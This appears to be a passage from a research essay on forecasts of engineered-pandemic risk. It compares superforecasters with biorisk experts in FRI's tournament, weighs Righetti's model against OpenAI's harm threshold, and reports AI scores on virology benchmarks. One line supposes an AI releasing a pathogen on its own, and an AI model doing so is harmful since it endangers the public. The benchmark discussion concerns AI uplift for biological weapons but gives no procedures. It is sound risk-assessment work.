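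A chain also covers only the route it describes. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, laboratory accidents and non-contagious weapons, and so regards the result as closer to a lower limit for the total risk. These omissions may partly explain why 0.15% is half the 0.3% in FRI's survey, which included accidents. The true gap is probably wider, because FRI counted only epidemics with over 100,000 deaths. Jackson and colleagues argue that the problem is more general for AI, because people can put a general-purpose AI to uses that nobody listed, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail.

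Terrorism is harder to model than equipment failure because attackers make choices. An attacker who meets one obstacle may try a different route, wait for better technology or copy someone else's success, and fixed probabilities for each step miss this. Defenders also adapt, which can lower the risk. Righetti's AI scenarios assume no new safeguards, so they estimate what would happen if nobody responded. Righetti acknowledges a long dispute over whether such calculations suit terrorism at all, and follows the common advice to keep the model simple and set out the arguments alongside the numbers. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but the model still doesn't account for attackers changing their plans.

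### Comparing the result with OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". Righetti treats $100 billion as the financial threshold and concludes that the first AI scenario reaches it. The scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which comes to $105 billion at $8.75 million per death, a value that US agencies use when deciding how much to spend on preventing a death.

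The financial comparison depends heavily on the value placed on each life and the number of deaths assumed. Nearly all of the $105 billion is the value placed on lives, which is not what "economic damage" usually means. Righetti separately estimates lost economic output at $0.57 million per death, which would come to about $7 billion a year. Using $3 million per life, another figure Righetti considers, reduces the total to $36 billion. At the American value per life, the pooled reviewers' figure of 6,000 extra deaths would come to about $53 billion, and the experts' figure of 2,000 to about $18 billion.

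The $105 billion estimate may also be too low, because Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, and a cost-benefit calculation should use averages. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, as many of Righetti's inputs do, ranges this wide put the averages at about four times the medians. The extra deaths would then be about 50,000 a year, worth over $400 billion.

The part of the definition about deaths is easier to apply, since both 12,000 and the pooled reviewers' 6,000 are in the thousands. But these figures are averages over many years, almost all of them without an epidemic, whereas the definition gives a size of harm and no probability. Any epidemic in the model would count as severe, even under the risk that exists without the new AI abilities. Murray and colleagues cite aviation as an example of a standard that includes both. US regulators require that failures which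 would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A company with a similar limit could compare Righetti's rise from 0.15% to 1.05% against it without first putting a price on the deaths.

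## Explanations of the gap between the groups, tested against the data

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' median forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100, but the two groups gave similar answers when FRI asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in a single year. The gap in the extinction forecasts could come from who the experts were, how few of them answered, what the questions covered, what each group believed about weapons and medicine, whether people reasoned from history, or how they handled very small numbers. Each explanation implies something different about the rest of the forecasts, so most of the explanations can be tested.

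### Who the experts were

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the movement's members treat preventing human extinction as a priority.

The 42% of experts who had attended a meetup could be enough to produce the experts' median of 1%, since a median reaches 1% once half the group answers 1% or more. If everyone who had attended a meetup did so, only about one in seven of the other experts would have to do the same. However, the 42% covers all 80 experts, and the share among the 14 biorisk experts may have been quite different. FRI keeps the participants' institutions confidential, according to a reply under Williams's post.

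Terrorism specialists might have given lower probabilities than the tournament's biorisk experts did. In May 2022, a month before the tournament began, an article in CTC Sentinel (2022), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concluded that bioterrorism had been rare and would probably remain so after COVID-19. The article mentions that technology could increase the threat, but finds that the pandemic had improved some terrorists' abilities only modestly, if at all. The article's conclusions can't be converted into a probability, but they seem closer to the superforecasters' view than to the biorisk experts'.

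The experts also selected themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that spending months in a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic. The experts who signed up were therefore probably more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out. The commenter cited the dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, as a sign that many experts had second thoughts.

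The experts expected fewer laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did, fewer attacks killing 100,000 people and, as Williams notes, fewer international public health emergencies. This counts against the explanation that the experts were simply more worried people, since they should then have given higher answers to every question. But they may have joined because of a specific concern about extinction, which need not make someone expect more small disasters. That kind of selection would also explain why the gap is widest for extinction.

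### Pessimism about everything

FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Some of this pattern makes sense, since AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Clancy therefore looked at a question unrelated to AI, the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or a similar natural event kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the least worried third gave 0.01%.

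Clancy concludes that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and thinks the first is more likely. Pessimists have a reason to make a career of studying catastrophes, while optimists have no special reason to enter forecasting tournaments or do well in them. Superforecasters who are too optimistic also find out when their forecasts fail, but specialists in catastrophe rarely get such feedback.

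This argument is weaker than it looks. Most dramatic events don't happen in any given year, so a tournament with questions about the next year or two may favour people who expect things to stay as they are. That habit would barely reduce their accuracy until a disaster happened. The correlation could also come from a considered belief about how well societies recover from shocks, since recovery matters as much after an asteroid impact as after an epidemic.

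General pessimism should raise the experts' forecasts by about the same factor for every cause of extinction. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about six times for natural pathogens. A comment on FRI's announcement gives the medians for nuclear war as 0.55% and 0.074%, a sevenfold gap. General pessimism might therefore explain a gap of six to eight times for engineered pathogens too, but that leaves a further factor of 12 to 17 unexplained.

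Most of that extra factor appeared during the tournament, when the superforecasters cut their estimate for engineered pathogens tenfold and the experts didn't.

How exceptional the gap looks depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. FRI compares percentage points, so it describes AI as the subject on which the groups were furthest apart. Their estimates of extinction risk differ by 2.62 points for AI and 0.99 points for engineered pathogens.

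### How fragile a median of seven is

Only seven biorisk experts answered the final question about extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that they gave 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The median is 1%. If the person who said 10% had said 0.01% instead, the median would be 0.1%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from hundredfold to tenfold.

Chance could also put too many worried people on such a small panel. Let p be the share of the whole field who would answer 1% or more. The median of seven randomly chosen members is at least 1% if four or more of them give such an answer, which has a probability of

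C(7,4)p⁴(1 − p)³ + C(7,5)p⁵(1 − p)² + C(7,6)p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷,

where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of seven. This comes to 3% if a fifth of the field would answer 1% or more, 13% if three-tenths would, and 29% if two-fifths would. The experts' median is therefore compatible with a field in which most people think the risk is lower, but hard to square with one in which hardly anybody thinks it is that high. The calculation assumes a random sample, which the tournament didn't have.

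Some evidence suggests that the experts' median was not due to chance. All 14 biorisk experts answered the same question before the tournament, and their median was already just below 1%. A small sample can't explain the superforecasters' tenfold cut either, since more than 70 of them completed the final survey. Having so few experts makes the size of the gap very uncertain, but it is unlikely to be the reason a gap exists.

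The two groups' estimates also overlapped. Clancy notes that the median superforecaster's estimate matches roughly the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' estimates. In a group of 14 experts, that would mean two or three gave estimates at or below the superforecaster median.

### The death toll matters more than the date

Nobody has practice forecasting as far ahead as 2100, so the groups might be expected to disagree more about later dates. The tournament asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity by each of three dates, and the table shows how many times higher the experts' median was than the superforecasters'. The second row uses Clancy's recalculated forecasts, which assume that AI neither wipes out humanity nor pushes economic growth above 15% a year, and that nothing else causes extinction first.

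| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 4.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Assuming no transformation by AI and no other extinction | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

The gap is narrower for 2100 than for 2030, so the distant date did not cause it. Part of the narrowing comes from what the experts expected of AI. Clancy's assumptions raise their forecast for 2100 from 10.25% to 14.62% but barely change the superforecasters', which goes from 4% to 4.16%. Without them, the two groups seem to agree about the yearly risk after 2050. With them, the experts' yearly risk for that period is 0.13%, and the superforecasters' is 0.05%. (The recalculation could mislead if the experts thought an AI was likely to release the pathogen, because it sets aside many of the futures in which that would happen.)

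Raising the death toll has a much larger effect on the gap. With the date fixed at 2100, the gap grows from a factor of 2.6 for the death of 1% of humanity to about four for 10% and a hundred for extinction. The later survey is consistent with this pattern. Its threshold was only 100,000 deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the groups' results as similar.

The later survey had different experts as well as a lower death-toll threshold, so by itself it can't show which of the two made the difference. But the tournament also had a question about attacks killing 100,000 people. The biorisk experts' median on that question was lower than the superforecasters', even though the same experts were far more worried than the superforecasters about extinction. This suggests that the death toll mattered even without a change of panel.

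### Whether defences can keep up

Two arguments from the tournament's team pages imply different patterns in the forecasts. The first is that technology will let more people make dangerous pathogens. That should lead to more attacks of every size, so a group that believes it strongly should expect many more attacks than a group that doesn't. The experts expected only 1.7 times as many attacks killing at least 1,000 people as the superforecasters did. The second argument is that attack is easier than defence. That should also make each attack deadlier, so the gap between the groups should grow with the death toll, as it does.

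The forecasts for natural pathogens also fit this explanation. One team wrote that faster vaccine development would probably prevent "slower spreading pathogens" from killing so many people. That is a good argument about most natural diseases, but it doesn't address an engineered pathogen that spreads too fast for vaccines to catch up. If the superforecasters expected medicine to work about as well against engineered pathogens as against natural ones, and the experts did not, that would explain why only the experts thought an engineered pathogen was much more likely than a natural one to kill a tenth of humanity.

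Clancy offers some support for the more hopeful view, arguing from past experience that scientists respond quickly to new threats. Even the experts seem to have expected the danger to pass, since in Clancy's recalculated figures their estimate of the yearly risk falls from 0.41% to 0.13% after 2050. Clancy does not know how much of this decline forecasters would credit to better defences. If they would credit most of it, the experts were worried about several dangerous decades rather than a permanent advantage for attackers.

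The numbers are consistent with a disagreement about defences. But Williams reports the arguments by team, so we can't tell whether the experts argued one side and the superforecasters the other.

### Whether anyone would use a weapon they can't aim

Many of the tournament's forecasters doubted that biological weapons are worth having. One said that bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are easier to aim, and was "struggling to see the incentive for a state" to use disease on a mass scale.

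But governments have seen uses for biological weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the American programme began as a deterrent, but its researchers came to value weapons that would make people ill for a while without killing them. Soviet planners considered attacking crops and livestock to damage an enemy's food supply and morale, and Stalin thought about using plague to assassinate the Yugoslav leader Tito.

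These examples are evidence against the claim that biological weapons have no strategic value, but most of them involve few deaths. They would justify a high forecast for the number of countries with weapons programmes and a low forecast for the number of attacks killing 100,000 people. The biorisk experts forecast both, with a median of 10.5 countries and no such attacks.

If states choose not to pursue bioweapons, better technology may not change their behaviour much. The essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* argues that many governments can afford to get around controls on materials and knowledge, especially since so much ordinary biology has military uses, and that working on their incentives makes more sense. On this view, AI would matter less for states, which can already hire specialists, than for small groups that can't.

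Some forecasters replied that technology could let attackers control whom a biological weapon harms, by targeting particular genetic groups or by making one population immune beforehand. Either method would make a large attack more attractive to a state. But a state that wants to spare its own people is not trying to kill everyone, so the reply supports a higher risk of mass-casualty attacks and only indirectly a higher risk of extinction. The wish to end humanity, which a few groups have had, is the motive that leads most directly to extinction.

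If the groups disagreed about motives, they would differ first in their forecasts of how many attacks and weapons programmes there will be. On those questions, their forecasts were less than a factor of two apart, or the superforecasters' were higher. Motives can therefore explain little of the hundredfold gap, unless the experts gave much more weight to the very few people who would want to kill everyone.

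### History and mechanisms

Superforecasters have a reputation for starting from how often something has happened, and specialists for reasoning about how it could happen. If this explained the gap, the superforecasters should have been closer to the historical record on questions that have one. There is no confirmed case of an attack killing 100,000 people, and the experts' median forecast was zero. The superforecasters expected 0.188 such attacks by 2050, so they must have allowed for something that hadn't happened yet.

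Reasoning about mechanisms doesn't reliably produce high estimates either. In Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, two experts estimated how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. One, Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND, started from the roughly 100,000 people in academic biology departments. After the two allowed for the necessary expertise, their estimates ranged from tens of thousands of people to fewer than a hundred. Two specialists can therefore disagree about a single step by a factor of more than a hundred, which is as large as the whole gap between the tournament's groups.

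The superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model don't fit the stereotype either, since they expected AI to increase the number of deaths by a larger factor than the experts expected.

Forecasters have no past human extinctions on which to base an estimate. The superforecasters may have extrapolated from the pattern of past attacks and wars, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did to reach a similar number, while the experts imagined specific disasters. Only written reasons from the participants could confirm this.

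### Very small numbers

People may give very different numbers for the same belief about a remote risk. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from this sample ten examples of other probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". Their median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

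In the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed both the answer format and the examples. It asked for odds instead of percentages, and its examples included a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. People may have thought extinction was even less likely than the rarest example and picked a probability slightly below it. Readers commenting on FRI's announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the odds format mattered more, and one proposed an experiment that would vary them separately.

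Both groups in the tournament used the same format, so the format can explain the gap only if it affected them differently. The experts' other answers are evidence against one such difference, that experts treated 1% as the smallest reasonable answer while superforecasters were comfortable with 0.01%. The experts' median for extinction from a natural pathogen was 0.01%, so at least half of them gave that answer or a lower one. They evidently thought engineered pathogens were much more dangerous, though they may not have had a good reason to choose 1% over 0.2%.

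The handling of small numbers is more likely to have affected the superforecasters. During the tournament, they cut their estimates of the probability of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens by about the same factor, although the arguments about the two are quite different. They might have found a reason that applies to both, such as the difficulty of reaching every remote population, or they might have become used to writing smaller numbers for anything that seemed extremely unlikely.

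An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning superforecasters and experts to answer in percentages or odds. When FRI announced its survey on language models in 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Zero attacks and a one-in-ten pandemic

The biorisk experts' medians seem to contradict each other. The experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by 2100. They also expected no biological attack by states or anyone else to kill even 100,000 people by 2050. An attack that killed 80 million would count toward both questions.

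The different dates explain little of this, because the experts already put the chance of the pandemic at 8% by 2050.

A median of zero means that at least half of those who answered gave zero, and a median of 8% means that at least half gave 8% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least one of them must have given both answers, but the rest could have been consistent. For that, the panel would have to be sharply divided between people who expect no large attack and people who see a serious risk of one. This is possible, since the respondents to FRI's later survey fell into two camps over whether a pathogen suitable for such an attack is already known. Some experts may also have written zero when they meant a small fraction.

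Accidents, which the attack questions left out, could explain part of the 8%, but explaining all of it would require a remarkably high chance that a modest outbreak turns into a global disaster. The experts expected only 0.5 laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050. For accidents to account for the whole 8%, about one in six such escapes would have to kill 80 million people, 80,000 times the threshold. Each tenfold rise in deaths would then make an escape only about 1.5 times rarer, compared with 2.6 to five times rarer for biological attacks in the superforecasters' forecasts.

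The superforecasters' medians are consistent with each other without any such help, though they could still be wrong. Their median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill 80 million people by 2050 was 1.5%. They expected 0.188 large attacks, so even if every such pandemic began as an attack, only about 8% of large attacks would have to become that deadly.

Williams suggests two explanations. The experts may have been thinking of a route that none of the questions covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. Or one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of the overall risk with their estimates of the ways it could happen. The second explanation seems more likely because it doesn't require an unusual belief about AI. Participants were short of time, most of the biological questions were optional, and no one had to compare one answer with another.

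We can't tell from this which of the experts' numbers to distrust. The 8% is more reliable if an expert thought hard about pandemics and rushed the attack questions, but the zero is more reliable if they considered each kind of attack and then answered the pandemic question from a general feeling of alarm.

### Why debate moved few people

If two people trust each other's honesty and share all their evidence, each should usually move toward the other's view. Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners of this kind, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and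 overestimated how worried others were about AI's long-run risks.

The extreme long-run forecasts may reflect a consistent belief that AI will be fairly harmless for some years and very dangerous later. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, because the participants had months to learn what the others thought.

Some participants blamed the format. One suggested in the comments on FRI's announcement that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The experts and superforecasters had debated in separate teams before FRI merged them, which gave each side time to settle on its own position. Another participant thought that teams of three to five people would have worked better. Some superforecasters may also have had little chance to question a biorisk expert, because there were only 14, spread over several teams, and half had left by the final survey.

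FRI later used the dispute over AI to test whether more discussion would narrow the disagreement. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, excerpts from his 80,000 Hours interview, describes a study of 22 people in two groups, one with a typical risk estimate of 25% and the other with 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. FRI also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. The best of them would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

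The two groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. Karger takes this to mean that they disagreed strongly about when AI would become dangerous, but also sees significant evidence for a deeper difference in worldview, for example in how fragile people think the world is and how well they expect regulators to respond.

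It is unclear how far this applies to pathogens. FRI kept the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the debates, so participants had little chance to persuade one another about them. They could debate the question about 1% of humanity, and the experts' final forecast was still 2.6 times higher than the superforecasters'. Parry and colleagues later found, however, that forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak moved closer together after respondents saw both the result of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Participants in the tournament had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial result may explain why the later forecasts converged. The later question also covered a single year, which gives people less to disagree about than human extinction does.

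### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation is that the two groups disagree about how deadly the worst engineered pandemics would be. This fits the findings that the gap grows with the death toll, that the groups differ much less about attacks, and that the experts distinguish more sharply than the superforecasters between engineered and natural pathogens. However, it doesn't explain why the groups disagree about how deadly these pandemics would be.

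The best-supported explanation for the gap is how the experts were selected. FRI recruited partly among people concerned about extinction, and its experts were also six to eight times more pessimistic than superforecasters about extinction from other causes. The next best-supported explanation is that the two groups may handle very small probabilities differently. This could explain why the superforecasters lowered both of their pathogen estimates by the same factor, but nobody has tested either group for it. The small number of experts is a weaker explanation than these two, because it could have exaggerated the gap but probably didn't create it.

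The idea that the groups disagreed about motives or about how many people could make a pathogen has less support, since their forecasts of attacks were fairly close. The claim that superforecasters relied on history while experts looked ahead fails on the one question where that difference would have been easiest to see. The idea that the distant date caused the gap has the least support, because the gap was wider for 2030 than for 2100.

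Several explanations can't be tested because FRI didn't collect reasons for the extinction forecasts. The experts who answered 1% or more may have had a specific idea of how a pandemic could kill the last survivors, may have been thinking of a hostile AI, or may have picked a number that felt small enough. The superforecasters may have reached 0.01% through an argument about remote islands or because they were practiced at giving very small probabilities. Asking only about the aftermath, such as whether isolated communities would survive and recover, might have revealed many of the reasons without prompting anyone to describe how to cause such a disaster.

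## How each group's forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast about extinction by 2100, but the people who made those forecasts also answered questions with much earlier dates. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 2022 participants on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The two groups scored almost the same, so these scores don't give a reason to trust one group more than the other on the questions still open.

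### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared people's forecasts with what happened and expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that questions about prices, tonnages and yes-or-no events could be combined. FRI reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which on a bell curve is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

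FRI also tried two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule gets a perfect score on every disaster that doesn't happen, so its success offers little guidance on how to forecast disasters.

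The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, enough to lift a typical forecaster to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The tournament's long-run results are also medians, so they may be more reliable than a typical participant's answer. However, a median of seven biorisk experts cancels out fewer individual errors than a median of 73 superforecasters.

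Biology probably had little influence on the comparison. The 38 questions included some on bioweapons, and Williams expected two others, on malaria deaths and on mRNA vaccines for diseases other than COVID-19, to resolve in 2024. FRI's summary highlights surprises in AI and climate technology but none in biology. Questions about unlikely attacks also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones over a few years. Under the Brier rule from the IARPA tournaments, someone who gave an attack a 1% chance scores 0.0002 if it doesn't happen, and someone who said 5% scores 0.005. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the second person thought the attack five times as likely.

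Only 14 of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in biorisk, so the tie between the groups mostly reflects forecasts by other experts on other subjects. Additional biological questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then.

### Four AI results that both groups thought unlikely

The largest surprises were on AI. FRI reports the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

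| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

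The experts did better on all four results, giving each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. The results were not independent, because general advances in language models contributed to all of them. Someone who underestimated those advances would have been wrong four times for one reason. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the 65 to 1 ratio found by multiplying each group's four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad result was also a poor forecast. Scored as a yes-or-no question, it would get a Brier score of 1.67, compared with 1.91 for the superforecasters' 2.3%, on a scale where 2 is the worst possible.

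These experts were AI specialists, so their better forecasts are no credit to the biorisk experts.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.6 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were about equal.

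Software improved faster than forecasters expected and industrial equipment improved more slowly, although two climate questions are too few to establish a general pattern. Making a pathogen with AI's help would involve both software and physical work, so the error on benchmarks doesn't justify raising a forecast of epidemics by the same proportion.

An earlier contest with different superforecasters gave a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the true scores fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts. The superforecasters, who came from the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt's own forecasts,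 informed by his knowledge of machine learning, and those of the Metaculus crowd were among the best calibrated. In both contests, people who knew the technology did somewhat better than the superforecasters.

FRI can compare the two groups' tournament forecasts again in 2030, when it can check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

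### Why a good record doesn't settle the long-run dispute

People often defend superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk by citing the group's record. This argument assumes that superforecasters are more accurate than the experts on questions that can be checked, and that accuracy on those questions carries over to questions about 2100. The tournament's near-tie is evidence against the first assumption. FRI tested something close to the second by examining whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks.

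FRI divided participants into four equal groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If skill at short-run forecasting helped people find the right answer about extinction, the most accurate participants should have leaned towards that answer, whether high or low. They leaned neither way, so the short-run accuracy of the people who estimated 0.01% or 1% is not evidence for either figure.

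Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite this result. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and luck in the scores makes real relationships harder to detect. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then show up as 0.15, because the true correlation is multiplied by the square root of that share. With all 169 participants, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, and many participants dropped out before the end. A modest relationship could therefore have gone unnoticed, and in the smaller group of biorisk experts, even a strong one might have.

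The participants who best predicted real outcomes did not tend to give the lower estimates. This weakens one argument for those estimates, which is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give them. It also supports the suspicion that the latter group scored well partly because they were familiar with their fellow forecasters.

Evidence from longer forecasts is scarce, but it suggests that the value of expertise depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* analyses geopolitical forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage. Nuclear proliferation resembles the tournament's question about how many countries will have biological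 weapons programmes, which may be a reason to prefer the experts' forecast of 10.5 to the superforecasters' 7. The finding is harder to apply to human extinction, because no specialist has ever had feedback on forecasts of it.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

General benchmarks such as MATH are only loosely related to pathogens. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more relevant, and FRI asked both biologists and superforecasters in its 2024–25 survey when AI would do well on the VCT.

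AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, describes the test's 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which combine text with images. The 57 virologists who helped develop them drew on obscure practical problems from their own experiments and tried to write questions whose answers would be hard to find with a search engine. A high score should therefore require more than textbook knowledge of virology.

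To set a human baseline, the researchers gave each expert questions from their own sub-field, leaving out any they had helped to write or review. This is a demanding comparison for an AI model because each expert answers only within their speciality, but the models still did well.

| Model | Share of expert virologists it outscored |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% |
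| o1 | 89% |
| o3 | 95% |

The figure for o3 is 94% in *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, which makes no practical difference.

FRI's survey instead asked respondents to forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists. A model can beat most individuals without beating a good team. A model better than 94% of virologists would outscore all five of a randomly chosen group about 73% of the time (0.94^5), and teams should be harder to beat than individuals because one member may know what another doesn't. FRI and SecureBio therefore ran a separate comparison with teams, which *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls a baselining study, and found that o3 matched the top team.

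### The respondents misjudged the AI of their own day

In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio announced a result for o3 that most respondents had expected only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) thinks AI had probably also met a second condition by then, which was strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. According to FRI, experts thought most of the abilities in the survey would likely arrive between 2030 and 2040.

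Respondents placed the milestone in the 2030s, an error of more than five years, but much of the progress had already happened. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about seven months before the survey began, and Cai (2025) confirms in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that it matched the median virologist on the VCT. The full version of o1, which outscored 89% of the virologists, came out in December 2024, the month the survey started. Both models were already available to the public when respondents made their forecasts, but nobody had yet published the scores.

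The respondents' forecasting errors are partly excusable because they hadn't seen the earlier results, which were the most useful information. Scores rose from the 53rd percentile to the 95th in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, so the earlier results would have given them a trend to extend. But this also means that a group that included many laboratory biologists knew little about what existing software could do in their field.

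The superforecasters made the same mistake. The experts in the later survey knew the tasks but, unlike the experts on AI questions in the 2022 tournament, had no particular knowledge of AI. Knowing the tasks apparently gave them no advantage in predicting when AI would master those tasks. A better panel for such questions might include people who build or test language models.

### Later scores and other tests

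OpenAI's and Google's newer models have since scored well above the virologists on the VCT. Results are less one-sided on some other laboratory tests comparing models with people. The first three rows below come from AI Frontiers, and OpenAI reported the last in 2026.

| Test | Model | Model's score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction) | o1 | 87% | 60% |
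| ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory procedures) | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench (finding faults in laboratory procedures) | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |
| ProtocolQA, as run by OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 43.8% | 54% |

The two ProtocolQA rows aren't directly comparable, because even the experts scored much lower on OpenAI's version. But a later model trailed experts by more on that version than o3 did on the original, which suggests that a test's format can change who appears to be ahead. A model may choose well from a list of answers and still do less well when it has to produce its own.

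Cai reports that AI-written procedures have worked when researchers tested them in real laboratories, so at least some of the ability that models show on written tests carries over to lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology who used language models outscored experts on three of the four computer-based tests that had an expert baseline. However, these novices did worse than the models did alone, so some of the models' ability was lost when a beginner had to decide what to ask and which answers to believe.

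Comparing AI with human experts is also becoming less useful as a warning. AI Frontiers points out that some companies now set their thresholds for concern so high that a virologist skilled enough to do serious harm might fall below them.

### What a respondent should believe now

AI met the survey's VCT condition well before early 2026, the test date the survey assumed, and newer models score even higher. If each expert now adopted the estimate they gave for AI meeting that condition, the median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

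A respondent who still gives 0.3% should explain why, because for most respondents that figure mainly reflected futures in which AI would fail the test in early 2026.

The most natural reply is that the test turned out to be a poor measure of real ability. How much this should lower the estimate depends on how strong the doubt is. Imagine a respondent who thinks the risk is 2.1% if AI passes and the skill is real, and 0.3% if AI passes but the skill is useless in practice. If this person originally thought the skill would be real with a probability of two-thirds, their conditional forecast was

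2/3 × 2.1% + 1/3 × 0.3% = 1.5%.

If they now lower that probability to one-third, the estimate becomes 0.9%, still three times the original 0.3%. To return to 0.3%, they would have to be certain that the skill is useless.

The 1.5% estimate should be lowered only because of information that the original question didn't contain, such as evidence that people do no better in the laboratory with a model that passes, or news of unexpectedly strong safeguards. The early pass isn't new information in this sense, even if it suggests that the test was easier than it looked. FRI had asked respondents to imagine a model passing by early 2026, so anyone who thought an early pass would cast doubt on the test should have allowed for this in their forecast. Lowering the estimate for the same reason now would count it twice.

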